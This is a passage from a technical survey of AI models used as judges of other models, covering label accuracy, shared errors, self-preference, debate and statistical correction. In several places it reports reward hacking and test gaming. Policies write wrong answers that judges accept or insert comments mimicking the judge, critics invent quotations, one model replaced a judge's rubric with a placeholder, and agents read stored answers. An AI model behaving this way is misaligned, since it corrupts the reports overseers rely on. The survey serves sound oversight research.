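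The two AI judges agreed with each other much more than the scholars did. They gave the same verdict on about 90% of 473 relations, mostly because both approved the great majority. Their kappa was 0.36. When only one judge objected to a relation, the objection was usually to its name. Only 12% of these objections were that the model had invented the relation.

Most of the mistakes the scholars found were also in relations that required interpretation. They rejected 44% of the relations called "symbolises" but 12% of those called "associated with". A judge may therefore be useful for catching invented claims even if it can't tell which of two interpretations is better.

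Wording is a poor guide to whether two interpretations agree. The later commentators explained the Tower of Babel in very different terms, but most said the builders had sinned by separating the lowest divine power from the others. When they wrote about the Shema, a central Jewish prayer, they used many of the same terms but sometimes disagreed about what Nachmanides had meant. A judge that relied on similar wording would wrongly label the first case as disagreement and the second as agreement.

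Marking criteria can also fail to penalize essays that argue the wrong side. Some essay topics in the Polish exam called for the writer to argue against a given claim, but the models often agreed with it. GPT-5.4 did so in two thirds of its attempts. Under the official marking scheme, essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for those that argued the right side. An AI judge that applied this scheme perfectly would therefore reward a policy almost equally for arguing either side.

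Tests of judges tend to leave out contested questions because they are hard to mark. Gao, Wang and colleagues discarded questions that were too contested to have stable marking criteria. Fewer than 1% of the criteria they kept concern how well an answer combines different scholarly views, which was also the models' weakest skill. The correlation of 0.77 between their best judge's marks and the historians' is therefore evidence of how well the judge marks facts and arguments that historians largely accept.

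*HistoRAG* (2026) describes a search system for historians in which a judge must cite specific evidence from a text before scoring the text's relevance to a research question. The paper argues that when historians disagree about what counts as relevant, written criteria may do less to make the scores accurate than to let scholars see and challenge the reasons behind them.

A developer could apply this to the question of who was to blame for the First World War by telling the judge to reward a response that sets out the evidence for each main view. Neither response in the invented pair does so, so a label of 0.5 would be reasonable. The same instruction would be a mistake for the Holocaust, where a response that gave deniers equal weight should lose. Someone has to decide which questions are still open before a judge can apply the right criteria. In HistoricalMisinfo, the researchers made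 that decision.

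## When the judged model is as capable as the judge

A better judge does not necessarily produce better labels, because the model it judges improves too. Benchmarks don't capture this because they keep the responses fixed while the judges change. JudgeBench, for example, still tests judges on mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024. During training, the policy keeps writing new responses, and as it improves, the worse response in a pair tends to look more like the better one.

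A simple model shows what this can do to accuracy. Suppose one response is better than the other by an amount *d*, and the judge's impression of that gap is off by a random, normally distributed error with standard deviation *s*. The judge picks the better response whenever the gap plus the error is above zero, so

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The judge is right 98% of the time when the gap is 2*s*, 84% when it is *s* and 69% when it is 0.5*s*. This is an illustration, not a measured law. Nobody has a unit for quality, and real judges' errors need not be normally distributed.

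Accuracy depends only on the ratio of *d* to *s*. If a new judge is twice as precise as the old one, but the gap has shrunk to an eighth of its former size, a ratio of 2 falls to 0.5 and accuracy drops from 98% to 69%.

That drop is less serious than it looks, because when two responses are nearly equal, choosing the worse one loses little quality. The average quality lost per label is the gap times the chance of a mistake. This loss is about 0.05*s* for a gap of 2*s*, 0.15*s* for a gap of 0.5*s*, and 0.05*s* for a gap of 0.1*s*. If the errors are random, a developer could also make up for the drop with about six times as many labels, by the earlier rule of thumb.

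Biases are a bigger worry, because they do not shrink with the gap. Suppose the judge adds 0.75*s* to the score of the longer response, which is the worse one. The judge is still right 89% of the time when the gap is 2*s*, but only 40% when it is 0.5*s*, which is worse than chance. A developer could easily overlook such a bias early in training and find later that it decides many of the labels.

### How judges trained on older responses handle newer ones

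Developers often train a smaller model for judging instead of prompting a large one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such judges perform when newer models come out, using olympiad-style maths problems with known answers. The older models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved 42% to 50%.

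As in the original JudgeBench tests, each pair contained a right and a wrong solution by the same model, and a judge had to pick the right one in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. The researchers trained three judges on pairs from older models and, separately, on pairs from newer ones. They then tested the judges on new problems, which were the same for both groups of models. The table shows the results for one of the three training methods.

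| Judge | Trained on pairs from | Score on older models' pairs | Score on newer models' pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No training | 30.8% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Older models | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Newer models | 57.6% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | No training | 33.8% | 29.1% |
| Ministral 8B | Older models | 56.7% | 53.3% |
| Ministral 8B | Newer models | 58.8% | 60.9% |
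| Mistral Small 24B | No training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Older models | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Newer models | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Across all three judges and training methods, judges trained on older models' pairs scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer models' pairs than on older ones. Training on newer models' pairs instead raised scores on those pairs by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It did little harm on the older pairs, where the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

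Outdated training is probably not the main reason for the drop. Judges with no training also scored lower on the newer models' pairs, by 3.5 points on average, compared with 3.6 for judges trained on older pairs. Newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot for a judge that has not seen many of them. But judges trained on newer pairs usually scored higher on those than on older ones, so the mistakes are not harder for every judge to spot.

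Training the old judge a little more on newer pairs takes less compute than retraining it from scratch. Singh and colleagues conclude that this removes most of the advantage of retraining, but the accuracies they report do not support that. With the one method they tried, retraining from scratch raised the three judges' accuracy on newer pairs by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4 points, while extra training raised it by 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7. The extra training was shorter than the retraining, so more of it might have helped.

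New problems lowered scores more than new models did. The best judge scored 81% on fresh solutions to problems it had seen in training, but 71% on solutions to other problems. Before training, it had scored about the same on both sets, so the other problems were no harder. The judge may have learned the answers to its training problems, which would inflate its score on them.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 14 subjects. Judges trained on older pairs lost at most 1.8 points on newer ones. All of these judges, and most of the models they judged, are small by current standards, so the direction of the results is more informative than their size. Retraining also requires new pairs with trusted labels. An answer key provides these for maths problems, but for condolence letters the developer would have to go back to human raters.

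### How many trusted labels a judge can replace

To estimate how often a new model is right, a developer could have a judge mark thousands of the model's answers, then use a small number of trusted labels to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no such correction can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

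The judge's labels cannot simply replace the trusted ones. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer is also right 90% of the time, while catching none of the model's errors.

To derive the limit, let *Y* be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *J* be 1 if the judge calls it right and 0 otherwise. The model's accuracy *b* is the probability that *Y* is 1, and the judge's agreement *a* is the probability that *J* equals *Y*. The judge is no more accurate than the model when *a* is at most *b*, and we assume both are at least one half.

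Without a judge, the developer averages *n* trusted labels. The variance of that average is

$$\frac{b(1-b)}{n}$$

With 1,000 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error is just under one percentage point.

Now add the judge, and let it mark so many answers that its overall approval rate is known almost exactly. If it approves more of the *n* labelled answers than it does of answers in general, the labelled sample was probably a lucky one, and the developer should lower the estimate:

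$$\hat{b} = \bar{Y}_n - \lambda\,(\bar{J}_n - \bar{J}_{\text{all}})$$

The term in brackets is zero on average, so this correction adds no bias whatever the value of λ. The best choice of λ is the covariance of *Y* and *J* divided by the variance of *J*, which reduces the variance to

$$(1-\rho^2)\,\frac{b(1-b)}{n}$$

where ρ is the correlation between *Y* and *J*. Each trusted label is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better, provided that it samples answers at random and knows nothing about them beyond these marks.

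The last step is to show that ρ² is at most one half. The paper's proof is long, but a shorter argument gives the same limit. The quantity 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in *Y* that remains once *J* is known. Let *e* be the probability that the best possible guess about *Y*, given the judge's mark, is wrong. The remaining variance is *e*(1 − *e*), which is at least *e*/2 because *e* is at most one half.

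How small can *e* be on average? Someone who sees only the judge's mark can accept it, reverse it, always say "right" or always say "wrong". The error rates of these four strategies are 1 − *a*, *a*, 1 − *b* and *b*. Because *a* is at most *b* and both are at least one half, none of the four is below 1 − *b*. The average remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2, which gives

$$1-\rho^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\rho^2} \;\le\; 2b \;\le\; 2$$

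If a model is right 90% of the time, the judge can make each trusted label as useful as at most 1.8 trusted labels without the judge. The developer who needed 1,000 trusted labels without the judge would still need at least 556 with it.

Experiments usually showed smaller savings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, leading models from 2024 more than doubled the value of trusted labels only when they judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 came close to doubling it for some models but never did. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no marks increased the savings somewhat.

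The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, each trusted label could be worth up to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. The limit can therefore be much higher for tasks where checking is much easier than answering.

Uncorrected marks from a weaker judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge marks true-or-false questions using its own answers, 80% of which are right. Two better models answer all of those questions correctly, plus some that the judge gets wrong, so their accuracies are 85% and 95%. A model loses a mark whenever it correctly disagrees with the judge, so the model with 85% accuracy scores 95% and the model with 95% accuracy scores 85%. Real models' correct answers do not overlap this neatly, but the order of the ten best models on MMLU changed considerably when Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions,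 supplied the answer key.

None of this limits how much a policy can learn from AI labels. The theorem concerns measuring a model's average accuracy without bias, whereas training mainly requires the better response to win more often than the worse one. Dorner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time and erred at random, yet still ranked models almost perfectly.

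The theorem does apply when a developer checks whether training has worked. Once the policy is as capable as the judge, the judge can replace at most half of the trusted labels needed to measure the policy's accuracy. A correction calculated for an earlier version of the policy may no longer be valid, because a judge's bias can differ greatly between the models it judges. So even if AI labels make training much cheaper, they may not do the same for checking whether the policy has improved.

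### Shared mistakes

Labels are less useful if the judge makes the same mistakes as the policy. If both treat Sydney as the capital of Australia, the judge will rate the policy's wrong answers above its occasional right ones, and training will make the mistake more common. The error is systematic, so collecting more labels does not help.

Models share mistakes much more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. If two models that were both wrong had each picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have chosen the same one a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

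Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but a judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the model it judges. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after accounting for their developer and design. Errors in the answer key could explain some of this. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models.

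Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement expected from two models' accuracies alone, as Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would give the same answer about 65.3% of the time. If the models instead agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42.

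The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that good models still get wrong does not seem to explain the trend.

Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers to about 8,700 questions without giving them a reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama got 51% of the multiple-choice versions right and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, with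 the larger judges mostly at the lower end.

Shared mistakes also limit what a developer can gain by combining several judges, since a vote won't correct a mistake they all make. The trend is discouraging, but both studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how often a current judge and policy share mistakes in long written responses.

### Judges that prefer their own responses

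*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied self-preference using news summaries written by people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. Each model compared its own summaries with the others' without being told who had written them.

The results show some self-preference bias even without human ratings of the summaries. If both models judged quality by the same standard and GPT-4 preferred its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own 30% of the time. But the two models' rates of preferring their own work added up to more than 100%, so at least one model overrated its own summaries.

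Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own summaries because they recognise them. GPT-4 could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. They then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to become better or worse at this, and found that the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also favoured summaries labelled as their own, even when the label was wrong. This is fairly strong evidence that recognition can contribute to self-preference, though the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

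A strong model may prefer its own responses because they really are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model compared with a much weaker one might correctly choose its own responses every time. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this explanation with maths, factual and coding questions, where they could check which response was right. Eleven judges each compared their own responses with those of the same seven models.

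The reply was largely correct. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. On maths problems where only one of the two responses was right, Qwen2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own. The figure was 81% to 89% for the strongest judges on the factual and coding questions.

When Qwen2.5 72B compared its own wrong response with a correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. When their own response was wrong, stronger models generally chose it more often than weaker ones did, although they were wrong less often. Models did this less when they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, and models trained to reason at length did it least.

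These figures may reflect the judge's mistaken beliefs about the answers rather than favouritism towards itself. A judge that believes the answer is 12 will prefer any response that says 12, whoever wrote it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the judge's own wrong responses with equally wrong ones from other models, which Chen and colleagues did not do. Either way, the result fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges do worst on questions they get wrong themselves.

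Self-preference also works differently in training than in a comparison between models. If the policy generated both responses, the judge cannot favour one model over another, but it can still favour the response that reads more like its own writing. Many such labels could gradually move the policy towards the judge's style.

### Preference leakage between related models

A judge may also favour a different model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a smaller student model to imitate each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against one another.

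The leakage score measures how much more a judge favours its own student than another judge does. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average of 50%. The score is the average of this excess and the equivalent excess for Gemini and its own student.

The leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 24% with one type of student model and 28% with another. It was 16% and 22% for Llama and Gemini, but close to zero both times for GPT-4o and Llama. Li and colleagues describe leakage as widespread, but every pair that showed it included Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may favor similar answers, in which case the score would not reflect any bias they share.

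The score also does not use human ratings, so it cannot distinguish bias from a reasonable difference in standards. A separate test on pairs that people had labelled gives better evidence of bias. In that test, GPT-4 wrongly preferred responses from models trained on its output about 18 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected them.

Leakage was lower when the judge was less closely related to the model whose text the student had imitated. The next table shows this for one type of student.

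| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Most of these students copied whole responses. When the student was instead trained with DPO on the large models' preference labels, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This makes sense because a label passes on only a choice between two responses, without the phrasing and layout a student would pick up from a model's full response. This is only one comparison with one type of student, but it suggests that preference labels spread a judge's habits much less than imitation does.

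Leakage does not seem to require judges to recognize their own students' responses, since the three judges did no better than chance at identifying them. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, so the responses did contain traces of the model they came from. Rewriting the responses to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between the GPT and Gemini models.

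A developer who uses the same judge for training and testing should therefore expect the test to overstate the improvement. Testing with a different model from the training judge's family reduces the overstatement but may not eliminate it.

### Students that outperform their labels

A policy can become more accurate than the labels it learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues trained a larger "student" model on labels from a smaller "supervisor" that had already been trained for the task, and the student often became more accurate than its supervisor.

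If a supervisor labels film reviews as positive or negative and gets one in five wrong at random, the rule that best fits the labels is still the correct one, and a student that already understands reviews fairly well can learn it. But the student can also learn the supervisor's systematic errors, such as labelling every sarcastic review as positive.

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the students had 7 to 9 billion. The table shows average accuracy.

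| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The students started 4 points less accurate than their supervisors and finished about 3 points ahead, with about two thirds of the gain that correct labels would have given them. The experiment therefore shows that a student can overtake its supervisor, but it does not show whether a student that is already ahead would still improve.

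Burns and colleagues proposed that the labels bring out knowledge the student already has. The new results partly support this. The student trained on the supervisor's labels correctly answered 72% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right. On the questions it answered correctly, it must have relied on something other than the supervisor's answers.

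Goel and colleagues argue that students also learn new things from the supervisor. On questions where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42% of the time. Some of that may be chance, since two training runs of the same model will not fail on exactly the same questions.

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The weaker correlation is a better guide to how much similarity itself matters. If models continue to become more alike, a policy may improve less when trained by a judge of similar ability, though this extrapolates from small models.

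These students learned answers to questions, and it is less clear how well the result applies to preference labels. The closest evidence is Lee and colleagues' experiment on helpful replies, where the policy improved using scores from the same model it had started as, so equal ability at the start was evidently no barrier. In Wang's experiments with maths questions, however, even judges larger than the policy failed to improve it much, because the policy learned to write wrong answers that they accepted. A student in the weak-to-strong experiments could not do this, because its supervisor's labels were fixed before training began.

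## Ways to check and improve a judge's labels

A developer can try to improve a judge's labels by adding judges, better evidence, automatic checks, a critic or a person. The largest measured gains come from giving the judge something it lacked, such as a stronger model's criticism of the answer. Asking more models the same question usually adds little, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

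### Panels of judges

A panel is meant to cancel out mistakes peculiar to one model, such as a preference for its own responses. Suppose three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 51.2% of pairs and exactly two are right on another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

If the three judges always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is right on only 80% of pairs, the same as a single judge, and the developer pays three times as much.

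Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) first argued for using panels of judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, a panel of smaller models from different families did better than one large judge, showed less self-preference and cost less than one-seventh as much.

Later results are less encouraging. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven companies and measured how many independent votes they were worth, using a formula from survey sampling:

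$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the first dataset in the table, φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

| Dataset | Panel majority | Best single judge | Predicted majority if errors were independent |
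|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The first three datasets test inferences between sentences, and the correct answer is the one most of 100 people chose. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the shared answers counted as mistakes by the judges may be reasonable readings. But RewardBench has fixed correct answers, and the panel was still worth only 2.0 votes there.

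The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs trusted labels to know which judge is best. Without such labels, a panel is a sensible way to avoid relying on a bad judge. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a panel can outperform one particular large judge without outperforming its own best member.

Choosing judges from different companies may do little to reduce the errors they share. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason in writing made their errors more alike.

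Choosing judges by their mistakes works a little better. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that even 32 judges were worth only about two votes on right-or-wrong errors. But in panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the most accurate judges with less accurate ones that made different mistakes raised the panel's accuracy, though only by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Finding those replacements also requires trusted labels.

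Repeated votes from one model add even less information. Yang and colleagues found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar. By Kohli's formula, five such votes are equivalent to at most about 1.05 independent ones.

### Leaving doubtful pairs to people

Disagreement within a panel of judges is a useful warning that a label may be wrong. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 32% of items and right on 90.9% of those. On the other 68%, their majority was right only 63.1% of the time. If people labelled all the disputed items correctly, overall accuracy would rise from 72% to 97%, but labelling two thirds of the items by hand would use up much of the saving from AI labels. The method costs less on tasks where judges disagree less often.

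A developer can also accept a response only when every judge approves it, as *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) does with database queries. Suppose three judges each accept 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three will accept only 0.8% of the bad responses, but only 51% of the good ones. If their errors are identical, requiring all three to approve gives the same result as using one judge.

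With a single judge, a pair is doubtful if its label is near 0.5 or the verdict changes when the two responses swap places. Many doubtful pairs will be near-ties, where a wrong label does little harm, so having people check them may waste effort. A judge that favours long responses can also be confidently wrong, and people will miss those errors if they check only the doubtful pairs. A developer should therefore have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well.

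### Search, tools and automatic checks

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the evidence a judge needs. You et al. distinguish two cases. The outcome may lie outside the response, as when a model reports that it has repaired a program and someone has to run the program to check. Or the judge may not know a fact, such as the current recommended dose of a drug, and has to look it up.

You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence or carry out extra checks, and found uneven gains on three benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly measured preferences, so they may understate the value of tools for factual questions. A web search can settle a drug dose but not which of two condolence letters is kinder. A judge can also find the right source and still reach the wrong verdict, as the study of French parliamentary debates showed.

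If a program can check a requirement, a developer has little reason to use a judge for it. A calculator would have caught the wrong book total that GPT-4 accepted. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a judge should be able to reject a response that passes such checks, but not approve one that fails them.

Wahi's argument comes from months of running systems in which one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. In one case, the model replaced the whole rubric of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 with a placeholder. The judge then gave no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s happened to be closer to the human average than the judge's real ratings were, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the software adopted the placeholder. A rule rejecting any output without ratings would have prevented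 this.

Rewriting the judge's rubric stopped helping after a while, and the only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge wrote its output. This evidence is anecdotal because the test sets had only 9 to 100 cases and most of the reference scores for code came from another model.

Automatic checks can also be wrong. One of Wahi's checks compared the contract passage a model had quoted with the passage a human reviewer had marked, and required at least 50% overlap. If the reviewer marked 20 words and the model quoted only the 9 that mattered, the overlap was 45%, so a good answer failed. Models can also cheat. Some agents found the stored answers and scored 100%, when their true score was 68%. Wahi now adds a few test cases that models can pass only by cheating, so a perfect score reveals it.

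### Debate and critique

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger models. The judge may be unable to find a flaw in an answer, but the opposing model can win by pointing it out.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks. On every task, it worked better than consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer. But consultancy is a weak baseline, because the assigned answer is wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks it helped little or not at all.

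A single critique may be enough to improve a judge's labels. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, by 7 to 16 points. Most of the gain came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, and accepting wrong solutions is the error a policy can exploit. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

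The critic made no difference in the other two pairings, where it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. A developer can test for both problems in advance, though five pairings are too few to establish a rule. The gains may also be larger than they would be in ordinary labelling, because the comparison was with a judge that had read the solver's defence of its own answer, which made the judge more likely to accept that answer, right or wrong.

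Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant experiment for training, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a policy on competition-style maths problems, with a weaker, fixed model as the judge. In the debate version, the policy also learned to critique its own solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
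|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Program that checks the final answer | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the program. Accuracy also held up as training continued, whereas with the judge alone it peaked and then fell. Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. Avoiding that decline probably matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

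Critics can also learn to mislead the judge. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. A rebuttal from the solver helped in that case, although it had made no difference with the stronger judge.

The same team also tried showing the judge two solutions at once, as is done to get a preference label. The policy learned to exploit this judge faster than it exploited a judge that saw a single solution, because the preference depended partly on things other than correctness. For questions with a right answer, it may therefore be safer to have the judge check each response separately.

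People may benefit from debates more consistently than AI judges do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without expertise to choose between two statements about topics such as supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, which is slightly better than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at 85%. GPT-5.2 rose to 90% and Claude fell to 79%, though Claude's fall may be due to chance.

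A strong debater can also make a weak judge look better than it is. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3 4B with GLM-5.1 in a debate, the final verdicts were right on 89.7% of LLMBar pairs, compared with 61.7% for Qwen alone. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% by itself, so a developer could have skipped the debate and used GLM-5.1 as the judge.

### Correcting an average score

A small set of trusted labels can show how far a judge's average score is from the truth. The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge marks a large random sample of *N* responses. People, or some other trusted check, mark a separate random sample of *n* responses, which the judge marks too. The corrected average is

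$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(\tilde{x}_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j - J(x_j)\big)$$

where $J$ is the judge's mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and $y_j$ is the trusted mark. The first term is the judge's average on the large sample, and the second is the average difference between the trusted marks and the judge's.

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 responses, and 400 other responses with trusted marks come out like this:

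| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually right | 270 | 10 | 280 |
| Actually wrong | 50 | 70 | 120 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Of these 400 responses, 70% are right but the judge accepts 80%, so its acceptance rate is 10 points too high. The corrected estimate is 78 − 10, or 68%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The 400 trusted marks alone would give 70% with a standard error of 2.3 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 570 of them.

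This formula is the correction from the previous section with λ set to 1. Later versions choose λ from the data. A λ of about 0.7 would be best here, making the 400 trusted marks as informative as about 640. The limit proved by Dorner and colleagues still applies, so a judge no more accurate than the model it judges can at most double the effective number of trusted marks.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) shows why such a correction matters. The researchers needed over 10,000 scores for ten models' diagnoses, too many for doctors to provide, so they used a panel of three AI judges and calibrated it on 300 scores from expert panels. The AI judges were consistently stricter than the experts, so their raw averages would have made every model look worse than it did to the experts.

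An April 2026 method goes further by estimating the judge's two error rates explicitly. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from the share of responses that the judge flags as failures:

$$q = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\theta$$

Here θ is the model's true failure rate, TPR is the share of real failures the judge flags, and FPR is the share of good responses it wrongly flags. In the example, TPR is 70/120, or 58%, and FPR is 10/280, or about 4%.

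Estimates of these rates are unreliable when there are few trusted labels. Shen and colleagues therefore use the trusted labels to compute a range for each rate, here about 53% to 63% for TPR and 3% to 5% for FPR. They then look for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the human and AI labels most probable, keeping TPR and FPR within their ranges.

In their tests, this lowered the mean squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9% compared with earlier methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately for each group lowered it by up to about 30%. If most of the error comes from chance, adding roughly 10% and 40% more trusted labels would give the same gains. But the estimate is biased when a true rate lies outside its range, which should happen about a quarter of the time for each of the 75% ranges that Shen and colleagues use.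 The method therefore helps most when trusted labels are scarce.

### Correcting each training label

Correcting an average doesn't correct the labels that a policy trains on. In the example, the developer learns that the judge is 10 points too generous, but not which of the 7,800 accepted responses are wrong. Subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't change any preference labels, because the difference between the two scores in each pair would stay the same.

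If a judge's errors follow a measurable feature, such as response length, a developer can correct individual labels. One way is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the trusted label from the judge's log-odds and the difference in length. Suppose the regression shows that the judge adds 0.01 to the log-odds for each extra word, beyond what the trusted labels justify. If the judge gives response A a probability of 0.70 and A is 100 words longer, the correction lowers the log-odds from 0.85 to −0.15. The corrected probability is 0.46, so the label now slightly favours B.

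This only works for features that the developer measured, and the size of the bias can change as the policy's writing changes. It can't remove random errors from individual labels, but those do less harm.

### A procedure for deciding whether to train on the labels

A team can test a judge for training as follows:

1. Sample pairs from the current policy, using the same mix of prompts as in training. Pairs from a public benchmark usually contain older models' mistakes.
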